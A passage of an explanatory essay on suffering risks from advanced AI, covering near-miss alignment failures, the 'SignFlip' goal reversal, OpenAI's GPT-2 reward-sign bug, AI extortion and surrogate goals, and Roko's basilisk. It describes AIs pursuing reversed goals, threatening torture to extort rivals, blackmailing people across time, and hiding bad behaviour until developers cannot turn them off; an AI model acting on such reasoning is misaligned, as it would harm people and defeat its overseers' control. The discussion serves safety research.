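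In a 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor turned this worry into a case for making s-risks a priority. They wrote for people who already cared about the distant future but thought mainly about extinction. Daniel made a similar case to effective altruists the following year. In 2022 Tobias Baumann published a short book, *Avoiding the Worst*, and wrote on LessWrong that it was mainly for effective altruists who give great weight to the long-term future. Rozas (2023) writes in *Review of the book* that Baumann argued s-risks are a sound priority because they are not negligible and what people do now can make them more or less likely.

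The idea has had some recognition outside this small group. According to the EA Forum, the careers charity 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning they might rank among the top problems after more study. The Center on Long-Term Risk now says on its *Research* page that its goal is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, which is narrower than Tomasik's original subject.

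### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects. Agential s-risks involve intelligent beings who cause harm on purpose. Natural s-risks come from processes in which nobody intervenes.

Digital workers are a standard example of an incidental s-risk. Suppose a company runs its factories with billions of small programs that learn from their mistakes through something like pain. The programs cannot speak, so nobody notices that they are suffering, or the owners notice but keep using them because painless programs are slightly less efficient. Daniel thought that the first sentient machines might be "voiceless" in this way. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create similar workers, or run detailed simulations of living creatures for research, without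 regard for whether they suffered. An AI with nearly the right values could also cause incidental suffering.

In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering deliberately. For example, a regime that has won a war might copy its enemies' minds onto computers and, out of revenge, make the copies suffer for as long as the machines keep running. Deliberate harm does not require hatred. Daniel described an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man called Matt wants a digital copy of a woman, Greta, to run her owner's household. She refuses, so, just to make her obey, he speeds up her experience of time until she has spent months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Althaus and Gloor worried that in conflicts between great powers, a ruthless side could similarly threaten to create suffering because it knows that a compassionate side would give up a lot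 to prevent it.

Wild animals are the usual example of a natural s-risk. Many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die soon after birth from hunger, disease or predators. If the same thing happens on many other planets, the total suffering could be enormous. Humans might also spread it by making planets habitable or sending microbes to them. The categories then overlap, because the suffering is natural but its spread is a side effect of a human project. Tomasik thought this less urgent than digital suffering because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and he expected human-level digital minds within a few hundred.

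### The case for priority

The case for ranking suffering risks first begins with scale. If the future contains vastly more minds than the past, even a small proportion of miserable lives could add up to more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Bostrom gave extinction such importance for the same reason, and both arguments depend on the same assumptions about how long civilisation will last and how far it will spread.

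But the scale of s-risks is not enough to make them the top priority. Daniel warned his audience against arguing that we should prevent s-risks first because they are the worst risks. He thought the premise that the worst risks should come first was false on nearly any set of values. A disaster may be too unlikely to worry about, impossible to prevent, or already receiving enough attention.

On probability, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that no single scenario has to be likely. Suppose there are ten independent ways for an s-risk to happen, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is:

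1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

That is about 18 per cent, and Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research showing that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. But the scenarios in this debate are not independent. Most of them require civilisation to expand far beyond Earth, and many require machines that can feel. If machines cannot feel, none of the scenarios about digital minds can happen.

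Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, arguing that they require only technologies that people who worry about AI already expect, superintelligence and sentient machines. This is a reason for anyone who takes the danger of extinction seriously not to dismiss s-risks as science fiction, but it does not show that the probabilities are close. An AI could kill everyone without creating any minds that suffer, so an s-risk needs something more to go wrong.

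The claim about neglect is easier to support. In 2017 Daniel knew of only one effective altruist organisation that focused explicitly on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor suggested psychological reasons for this. Thinking about vast suffering every day is depressing, while working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, but the victims of an s-risk may be strange, small minds in the distant future. Neglect matters because the best opportunities may still be open when few people work on a problem.

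Ways to prevent the worst futures may also be hard to find. Althaus and Gloor thought preventing these futures would be easier than creating an excellent one, which they compared to hitting a bull's-eye. That seems plausible for measures such as preventing great wars or stopping cruel people from gaining power, but less so for projects whose effects depend on what a superintelligence will do thousands of years from now.

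### How the ranking depends on ethics

Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad when nothing good comes of it. Any view that gives equal consideration to everyone, wherever and whenever they live, therefore provides some reason to prevent s-risks. Whether preventing them comes first depends mainly on how much suffering counts compared with happiness, and on how much of each the future will contain.

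Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the best-known. In its strong form, minimising suffering is the only thing that matters morally, so happiness has no weight. Weak forms count happiness but give suffering more weight. Other views in the family may treat the duty to relieve suffering as especially strict, or compassion as the most important virtue, without adding up suffering or happiness.

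Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that can make up for a given amount of suffering. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. If most tickets are good, people should buy more. Someone who gives suffering a lot of weight may prefer to remove the worst tickets.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can flip. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will contain on average 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. Let *w* be the weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness. With the same money, a donor can fund one of two projects. The survival project raises the chance that humanity survives by one in a million. The suffering project leaves that chance alone but reduces expected future suffering by two parts in a million, or 20 millionths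 of a unit. In millionths of a unit, their values are:

survival project = 100 − 10*w*

suffering project = 20*w*

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Survival project | Suffering project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | −100 | 400 |

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight (*w* = 1) should fund the survival project. The other project ranks first once *w* passes about 3.3, which is not an extreme view. When *w* is above 10, the survival project does harm, because the average future then contains more weighted suffering than happiness.

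The ranking depends just as much on what the future will be like. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected happiness to exceed suffering by a million to one. If that were true, and the suffering project still removed the same proportion of the suffering, the donor would have to weigh suffering more than 300,000 times as heavily as happiness to rank that project first. Althaus and Gloor thought the ratio far too high, given how little anyone knows about the future. They agreed that future happiness probably exceeds future suffering, perhaps by a lot, if both have equal weight. But they thought most of that happiness would come from a few unlikely and extremely good outcomes, so a typical future might be much less good than the average.

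Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who are unsure which moral view is right divide their efforts. But this uncertainty is only a reason to give s-risks some attention, not to rank them first. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's introduction to the subject, is suitably careful in recommending s-risks as a top priority especially to people who already find them morally important or neglected.

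Knutsson's argument rests on when it is acceptable to put someone else at risk, and does not depend on adding up happiness and suffering. Most of us would forgive a driver who goes a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but not one who does it only to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks that colonising space for the sake of future happiness is more like the second case. The people who would suffer in a bad future have not agreed to the risk, and they would have no chance of the happiness, because a good future would contain different people. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally avoid making large-scale suffering more likely.

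This explains why many people dislike trading one person's agony for another's pleasure. But it may imply too much, because it also counts against having children, since every child faces some risk of terrible suffering and cannot consent to it. Knutsson seems willing to accept some of this, since he calls not creating people an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Readers who think having children is usually fine will want to know why a large and mostly happy future is different.

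### Speculative probabilities

The most common objection is that nobody can know the probability of events like these. Some critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should obey God even if God probably does not exist, because hell would be so bad. Daniel replied that the comparison is unfair because Pascal gave no good reason to fear one hell rather than another, while people who worry about s-risks rely on scientific theories and on technologies that others expect for reasons unrelated to s-risks.

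The reply works against the charge that s-risks are arbitrary, but not against the charge that the numbers are guesses. Tomasik's calculations show how much can depend on those numbers. He considered whether humans should colonise space before aliens who might be less compassionate do. He gave a value of −1 to colonisation by aliens, or by an AI without human values, and −0.5 to colonisation by compassionate humans. If humans have only an even chance of keeping control, colonisation from Earth is worth −0.75 on average. If humans stay on Earth, the expected value is −1 times the chance that aliens colonise space instead. Humans should therefore go only if that chance is above 75 per cent.

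Tomasik thought it was hard to be that confident. But if humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, the threshold falls to 55 per cent, and someone who disagreed slightly about aliens could reach the opposite conclusion. He gave this as a main reason he was uncertain whether space colonisation would be good or bad.

### Whether machines can suffer

Most of the largest s-risks require machines that can feel. Daniel said that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle. We could accept this and still not know which machines would suffer, or how much. Tomasik often wrote about whether we would "consider" a program to be suffering, which leaves it unclear what fact, if any, could settle the question.

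Suffering is hard to compare even in animals that people can observe. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) reports how two experts rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens similar scores, −8 and −7, but one gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them a −8. If experts disagree about whether a chicken's life is good or terrible, nobody should have much confidence in estimates of suffering in programs that do not exist yet.

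Doubt about whether machines can feel also weakens the case for putting survival first, because Bostrom's highest estimates of the value of survival include minds that run on computers. If those minds cannot feel, most of the expected happiness disappears along with the suffering. Suffering among wild animals on other planets would still be possible.

### Whether happiness could balance suffering

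Most of the scenarios above could produce happiness instead. Programs could learn through pleasure rather than pain, and an indifferent AI might create happy workers by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes this but gives two replies. First, anyone who gives suffering even slightly more weight than happiness will find that accidental pain matters more than accidental pleasure, other things being equal. Second, the things people value are complex and hard to produce by accident. If a mind with no past or relationships existed for only a few seconds, intense joy might not make those seconds seem very valuable, but agony would still make them seem bad.

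Critics can reasonably answer that these replies rely on the asymmetry in dispute. People who think joy is as good as agony is bad will value those few seconds of joy. Critics can also point out that most humans prefer happiness, so a human-controlled civilisation should create much more happiness on purpose than suffering by accident.

Knutsson goes further than most and denies that positive well-being exists. He writes that when he examines his own experiences carefully, he finds relief and the absence of trouble but nothing above neutral, even in what people usually consider life's best moments. He thinks people who report joy may be describing the same kind of experience differently, though he does not claim they are mistaken about what they feel and admits he is unsure what more to say. Most people will not find this persuasive, but the case for prioritizing s-risks does not depend on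 it. In the donor example, a person who values happiness but counts suffering four times as much still funds the suffering project.

### The world destruction argument

The most serious moral charge against negative utilitarianism is that it would justify killing everyone. If only suffering matters, a painless end to all sentient life would be better than any future that contained suffering, even a paradise in which one person had one mild headache. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to outweigh. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. More recently, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violence.

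Knutsson (2019) replied that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has the same problem. It would approve of killing everyone if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. It would also approve of killing everyone in a paradise with no suffering if the killer could replace them with beings whose total happiness was slightly greater. Dale Jamieson pointed out this "replacement" problem in 1984, but philosophers have mentioned it much less often since then.

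Knutsson thinks the traditional view fares worse. He argues that preventing suffering is at least a familiar justification for killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, while making room for happier people is not. These comparisons are limited, though, because the officer shoots someone who is threatening others, whereas killing everyone would mean killing billions of people who threaten nobody and want to live.

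Knutsson also discusses whether killing everyone could ever be the best option in practice. Life that suffers could evolve again, and human extinction would leave wild animals to suffer without anyone who might one day help them. An AI that killed humanity might go on to create far more suffering elsewhere. Trying to kill everyone would also destroy the trust that people need to achieve their other goals. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to try, but Knutsson accepts that they do not remove the problem, because the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if the circumstances were different. He says the same about the proposal that utilitarians should follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating case by case. Following the rules might lead to better behaviour, but it would not change the theory's standard of what is right.

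He therefore concludes only that the argument is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. Someone could just as well take it as a reason to reject both and accept that people have rights that no total of happiness or suffering can override.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson agreed that many common objections to negative utilitarianism also apply to traditional utilitarianism, and looked for new ones that apply only to the negative kind. The reply claims that traditional utilitarianism has matching problems that are worse. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revised negative utilitarianism to concern the frustration of needs, partly to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

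The charge does not apply equally to everyone who worries about s-risks. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness will still want humanity to survive if the future is likely to be good enough. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever its consequences can give suffering any weight without approving of murder. In his 2025 article, Knutsson himself recommends helping victims of war, encouraging compassion and preventing dangerous conflicts, all of which people who want a long future can also support.

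Tomasik expected space colonisation to increase suffering, but he advised people who shared this view not to fight it. He thought they would probably lose and would make enemies of the people whose decisions mattered most. He proposed a bargain in which they would accept colonisation if its supporters took precautions against suffering. He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never involved cheating first. Tomasik added that people trying to reduce suffering should be ready to stop cooperating for a while if the other side ignored them.

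His advice is sensible, and it has probably made the idea of s-risks safer. But most of his reasons for cooperating are strategic, so they are less persuasive to someone who believes that time is short, that the other side has already cheated, or that one drastic act could decide the future. That person would need another reason not to harm people, such as a belief that people have rights.

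## How a flawed friendly AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

An AI that shares most human values could turn out worse than one that shares none, even though the people who proposed friendly AI hoped it would prevent both extinction and vast suffering. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people will create a great many minds, and they may be miserable if it is wrong about what makes people happy. One that cares only about paperclips has no reason to create minds unless they help it make paperclips.

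Tomasik discusses this kind of failure, called a near miss, on his website Reducing Suffering. He uses the term for harm that comes from almost succeeding at building a friendly AI. In workplace safety, it means an accident that almost happened but hurt nobody.

### Minds that a mistaken AI might make

Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, so the brains it designs are a little abnormal and suffer from severe mental illness. The suffering is incidental to the AI's goal. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, recalls in *Occupational Infohazards* that Nate Soares talked about similar "hellscapes", in which an AI has learned that consciousness matters but has badly misunderstood what else people value.

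Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe other ways this could happen. An AI might learn human values by studying what people have cared about, some of which now looks pointless. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might give women improper sexual dreams, and they thought this mattered more than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these could preserve suffering it was able to end. Or its makers might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some owners would almost certainly be cruel.

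An AI could also follow its instructions perfectly and still cause suffering because the instructions took too little account of other moral views. Bostrom estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed. If an AI designed to maximise total happiness took this estimate literally, it would count a day spent designing painless robots as a loss of nearly 10^19 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor suggest that, to avoid the delay, it might send out robots that suffer.

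An AI with goals unrelated to ours might also create workers that feel pain, rather than leave the universe empty. Sotala and Gloor add that joy may exist mainly to encourage animals to play and so build skills of their own, and an AI in complete control might not want its workers to do that. Those workers could then feel fear and pain but very little pleasure.

Tomasik does not claim that near misses are worse overall than AIs with goals unrelated to human values. An AI with roughly human values might prevent the most extreme agonies, such as being eaten alive, while one designed to make paperclips would simulate them whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very few minds that could feel anything. He worries most about a small group of near misses that could be bad enough to outweigh all the others.

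### When safety work could do harm

If near misses are possible, research that makes an AI's goals more human does not automatically make the future better. An invented example shows why. Suppose that an empty future has a value of 0, complete success has a value of 1, and a near miss has a value of −*h*. A programme of safety work takes 5 percentage points of probability away from the empty future. Of these, 4 go to success and 1 goes to a near miss. The expected value of the future then changes by:

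0.04 × 1 − 0.01 × *h*

| Badness of a near miss (*h*) | Change in expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.06 |
| 100 | −0.96 |

On balance, the work helps if *h* is below 4, does harm if *h* is above 4, and does neither at exactly 4.

Nobody knows the value of *h*. It compares two hypothetical futures, and it depends on how many minds a mistaken AI would create and whether they could feel. It also depends on ethics, because someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness will put *h* much higher than someone who weighs them equally. If the minds were unhappy but still mostly glad to exist, many people would consider a near miss better than an empty universe, which would make *h* negative.

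The average *h* can also depend on very rare cases. If 999 out of 1,000 near misses have an *h* of 1 and the other has an *h* of 10,000, the average is about 11. The safety work then does more harm than good, although it would help if that one case could not happen. Two people could therefore agree about nearly every kind of near miss and still disagree about whether the work does more harm than good. The split of 4 points to success for each point to a near miss is also invented. If the split were 99 to 1, *h* would have to be above 99 for the work to do harm on balance.

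Tomasik compares the problem to the Laffer curve in economics. A government collects no income tax at a rate of zero, and none at 100 per cent if everybody stops working, so revenue must peak somewhere in between. Similarly, the risk of a near miss would be almost zero with no research on alignment (the effort to give AI the right goals), because nobody would be aiming at human values. It would also be zero if the research were perfect, because the AI would have the right goals. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes.

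Past that peak, more research turns near misses into successes. Moving one percentage point of probability from near miss to success is worth 0.01 × (1 + *h*), so the research is more valuable when a near miss would be worse. A high *h* is therefore a reason not to leave the research half done, and could support either stopping early or working much harder. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

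### An AI with human values reversed

The worst near miss is an AI whose goal is the exact negative of human values. If a friendly AI would try to maximize V, a measure of how good a future is by human standards, this AI would try to maximize −V, so it would seek the worst future it could bring about. Taylor calls this an "anti-friendly" AI, and recalls that one of the first community members she talked with at length wondered whether even a small chance of one meant it would have been better if life had never existed.

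Tomasik calls this case SignFlip and gives two ways it could happen. A cosmic ray could change one bit in the computer's memory, or a programmer could leave out a minus sign. Engineers can guard against both with error-correcting memory and separate teams who check each other's work. He considers SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

His example from ordinary life is an email that hackers sent to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. It warned him that someone had tried to get into his account. An aide meant to reply that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got in. The reply was dangerous because it was right except for one small part. A correct reply or complete gibberish would have done no harm.

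Like a friendly AI, an anti-friendly AI would have to get almost everything about human values right. A machine that maximised the negative of a crude or mistaken account of those values would produce a strange outcome that might kill everyone but probably would not torture them. This makes SignFlip unlikely, but it also means that describing human values more accurately makes a reversal worse. Tomasik notes that persuading humanity to care about insects would make the AI more likely to fill the universe with tormented insects if the sign then flipped.

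Tomasik also makes a rough calculation. If the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it could, values that oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but an AI with those values reversed could cause all the suffering possible. On these numbers, a chance of reversal above one in a million would make it harmful on balance for such values to exist. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it is right. It has very little bearing on any one person's influence, because nearly everyone already thinks agony is bad, and a reversed AI would pursue agony whether or not a few more people had campaigned against it.

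### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed that designers should reduce this danger by keeping their AI far away, in the space of possible designs, from any AI that would cause an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He called an AI with such an outcome a hyperexistential risk. An AI that contains an exact description of V violates this principle, since one small change turns it into an AI that pursues −V.

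Yudkowsky first considered adding a decoy to the AI's goal. The designers could make the goal U = V + W, where W makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe in pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But he thought this would fail, because the AI would predict that nobody would write the string if its goal did not mention it, and so would leave W out when designing its successor. He suggested choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway, and giving it just enough weight that the AI would make a small effort to prevent it.

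He preferred instead never to give an early AI a complete description of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Even if its goal were reversed, the AI could not pick out the worst futures, because it would have no information about which bad ones were worst.

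Yudkowsky did not think designers could keep an AI far from ordinary catastrophes. He argued that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. People can only try to prevent the errors that lead to such catastrophes. But he thought the very worst outcomes were a small set that an AI would have to aim for, so designers could stay well away from them without giving up much.

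The drawback may be larger than he suggested. His principle implies that nobody should ask an early AI to work out human values in general, which is what he wanted from coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Two readers raised further problems in comments on Arbital, the reference site where his text appeared. One pointed out that an AI that could not tell death from something worse would refuse to help a very ill person begging to die. The other could not see how a machine could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with pain.

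The second problem is more serious for today's AI systems than for the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture, and designers could not easily keep that knowledge from them. At most, they could keep it out of the part of training that shapes what a model tries to do.

### The sign error in OpenAI's work on GPT-2

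Something like SignFlip has happened once on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to use human judgements to train a language model that could already write fluent text. The researchers showed people four continuations of a passage at a time, asked which was best, and trained the model to write more of what people preferred. In one task, they wanted positive, cheerful text.

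The training score had two parts. One was a reward *r*, which was higher for text that people would like. The other was a penalty *D*, which grew as the model's writing moved away from ordinary language, so that it could not earn a high reward with nonsense. If β is the weight on the penalty, the model was meant to maximise:

*r* − β*D*

During a revision of the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI explained that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The simplest way to understand this is that reversing the whole score gives −*r* + β*D*, which rewards nonsense. Reversing the penalty a second time restores its proper effect:

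−*r* − β*D*

The model therefore kept writing good English but learned to produce whatever people would like least. The researchers had told their raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening words were innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the assembly line.

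The episode shows that a single mistake can reverse a system's goal and leave its abilities intact. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the model learned to produce the worst kind of text from ratings that people had supplied to prevent it. If the raters had given all unwanted text the same low mark, nothing would have pushed the reversed model toward this kind in particular. But the output was the worst only according to one set of instructions. GPT-2 had no representation of human welfare to reverse, and its researchers could delete the results.

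Participants in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* disagreed about how far the incident applies to more powerful systems. One estimated that if an AI began training with no knowledge, the chance of such a bug leading it to kill everyone before anybody noticed was less than one in a million, because it would behave badly long before it was clever enough to hide this, and its developers would turn it off. Others replied that developers might be careless or in a hurry, or that the error might appear after training had finished. One thought that even one in a million was too high for an outcome this bad, and that spending a few more hours checking code would be an easy way to lower it.

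The reassuring estimate depends on the AI starting out ignorant. But GPT-2 had already learned to write before the faulty training began, and developers still usually give language models most of their knowledge before adjusting their behaviour. The same participant accepted that a bug of this kind could be dangerous in an AI that already knew a great deal and then received a goal that it took literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current models fall between the two cases, since they have this earlier knowledge but receive no single formula for human values whose sign could flip. Developers also test them repeatedly, and a complete reversal is one of the easiest errors to notice, though a subtler mistake about what makes a life go well would be much harder to find.

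### Threats and surrogate goals

A correctly built AI could still lead to terrible suffering if a rival that wanted its resources threatened to create millions of minds and torture them unless it gave way. Yudkowsky observed that for an AI that pursues V and can be extorted, the most effective threat is the worst possible future by the standard of V, so having good values tells an enemy what to threaten. (Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment from LessWrong, involves a threat by a future AI against people alive today.)

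The AI could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If rivals believed it would keep to this policy, they would have less reason to threaten it. But a rival might not understand the policy, or might already have committed itself to carrying out its threats, and then the torture would happen.

Baumann suggested another remedy in 2017, called a surrogate goal. The AI's owners make it care about something extra that matters to no one else. It cares about this as much as it cares about the thing they want to protect, so a rival can threaten the surrogate instead. If the AI refuses to give in and the rival carries out the threat, nothing of real value is lost.

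Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival demands resources worth 10 and threatens to cause suffering worth 100. The AI gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the rival carries out its threat whenever the AI refuses. The average loss is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

Now suppose the AI cares just as much about stopping the rival from burning a particular pile of worthless paper. The rival threatens to burn the paper, and the AI still gives in 80 per cent of the time. The rival gets resources worth 8 on average, as before, so it has no reason to object to the surrogate goal. The real loss falls from 28 to 8, because when the AI refuses, the rival burns paper instead of creating minds to torture.

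*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies surrogate goals to AI agents that run on large language models. It treats these goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, the term Oesterheld and Conitzer used in 2022 for changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off. In the version it studies, the agent must respond to threats against the substitute exactly as it would to threats against the original. An owner who uses this approach does not need to judge each side's bargaining strength, which would be difficult between two AIs that nobody fully understands.

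The surrogate goal also has to be credible. If the rival suspects that the AI does not care about the paper, it will threaten the real target. Even a rival that believes the AI cares may have no reason to threaten the paper instead, since both threats work equally well. One solution is to make the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real target. But a rival that does not understand surrogate goals might keep making those threats, and the AI would then refuse more often in the cases where refusal does real harm.

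Surrogate goals might also encourage threats. Other people might punish a company whose AI threatened torture, but hardly anyone would mind if it threatened to burn some paper. In the invented example, the benefit disappears if there are three and a half times as many threats.

Yudkowsky's objection to his own decoy may be less of a problem here. His AI wanted to get rid of the decoy because it created a new worst event that would otherwise never happen. An AI that cares equally about the paper and the suffering gains nothing by no longer caring about the paper if rivals would then threaten the suffering instead. But if it expects that caring about the paper will attract more threats, it has a reason to stop.

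### Whether better alignment lowers the risk overall

Most people who work on alignment think it reduces s-risks as well as the risk of extinction. Sotala and Gloor, writing for an organisation devoted to reducing suffering, recommend general alignment work for this reason. Hardly anyone wants a future full of misery, so an AI that did what people wanted would avoid creating one. It could also prevent suffering from other causes, such as economic competition. Bostrom worried that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be the most productive, so companies that treated them kindly could go out of business. A powerful and friendly AI could prevent that kind of competition. In a comment on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, someone speaking for people at MIRI adds that a sufficiently general solution to alignment would hopefully protect digital minds too, since we care about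 the suffering of minds in general.

"Hopefully" matters in that sentence, because people often don't act as if they care about all minds. The announcement of a paper, *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, warns that aligning powerful AI with our present values could make our moral failings permanent. Factory farming is an example. An AI that faithfully copied the priorities of people who eat factory-farmed meat might treat digital workers much as those people treat chickens, and its developers would consider it a success.

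One response is to put more effort into preventing the worst failures. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) called such measures "fail-safe". For example, an AI could have a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. But Sotala and Gloor warned that the obvious backup, reducing suffering, would be a poor choice if there were several powerful AIs, because the others could control an AI with that goal by threatening to cause suffering. A more mundane backup goal, such as giving people more time to solve the problem, might be safer.

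Whether alignment work as a whole does more harm than good depends partly on what would happen without it. In the earlier example, a future ruled by an unaligned AI had a value of 0, but the value might be −1 if that AI would create suffering workers and simulations. Safety work that moves 5 percentage points of probability away from this future would then gain an extra 0.05, and it would do net harm only if near misses were more than 9 times as bad as success is good, rather than more than 4 times. People who expect unaligned AIs to create a lot of suffering therefore have less reason to worry that alignment will backfire than people who expect such AIs to leave the universe lifeless.

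The effect of more alignment research also depends on how AI projects are likely to fail. If developers are so far from their target that most failures would be complete, some of their progress will create near misses, but if they are already close, more work will mostly prevent them. Tomasik thinks that people who fear near misses probably have better options than trying to change the total amount of alignment research, such as studying how to avoid near misses. That would be useful whether developers are near their target or far from it, and would not require people who want more alignment research to stop pursuing it.

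## Roko's basilisk and the ban on discussing it

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a friendly AI, once it existed, might torture people who had known it could exist and had not done all they could to help build it. If people foresaw this threat, they would work harder, and the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument supposedly put a person in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, and the site banned the subject for about five years.

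### What Roko argued

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed article, traces the post to a question Roko had asked the day before about how people could give everything they had to reducing existential risk without feeling guilty about neglecting those they loved. He then considered whether an AI might punish donors who knew about existential risk but gave less than all their disposable income, while sparing people who had never heard of it. A wonderful future might therefore be "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of the people who had tried to bring it about.

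The AI's reason would be utilitarian. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a friendly AI that arrived a day earlier might save them. If the donors were already dead, the AI could punish simulations of them instead. The threat of punishing a simulation would frighten only people who think a simulated copy of them would really be them, as Yudkowsky and many of his readers did.

Roko also proposed an escape. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepts, everything that can happen happens in some branch of the universe. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and resolves to donate the winnings will therefore give away a fortune in at least one branch. Roko hoped the AI would accept this as payment.

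LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko meant the post as an argument against building an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 plan for a friendly AI. Roko wanted a design that could not punish people who worked on existential risk. Later accounts often describe the post instead as an attempt to scare people into giving money.

### How a threat could seem to reach back in time

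An AI that exists in 2100 cannot cause anything to happen in 2010, but Roko thought its threats might matter anyway. Newcomb's problem helps explain why. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes the standard version, in which you may take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

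Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers who study the subject, recommends whatever action will cause the best results. The money is already in box B or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. But suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The average winnings are then:

box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

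Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory to try to explain why you should take only box B. Under this theory, you choose as if your decision set the output of every copy or prediction of your decision-making. The predictor used a model of you, so if you are someone who takes only box B, the model's output was also to take only box B.

The theory also changes the recommended choice in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In LessWrong's version, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves can only end up with $10 or $1, so they should cooperate. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, notes that some decision theorists recommend cooperating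 with any sufficiently similar opponent, an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

Roko turned this method of cooperation into blackmail. In a simple example, Alice lives now and Bob, an AI, will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly and is certain that someone will build him, she can work out what he will do, which gives her a reason to pay now. Alice is responding to her own prediction, so nothing travels back in time.

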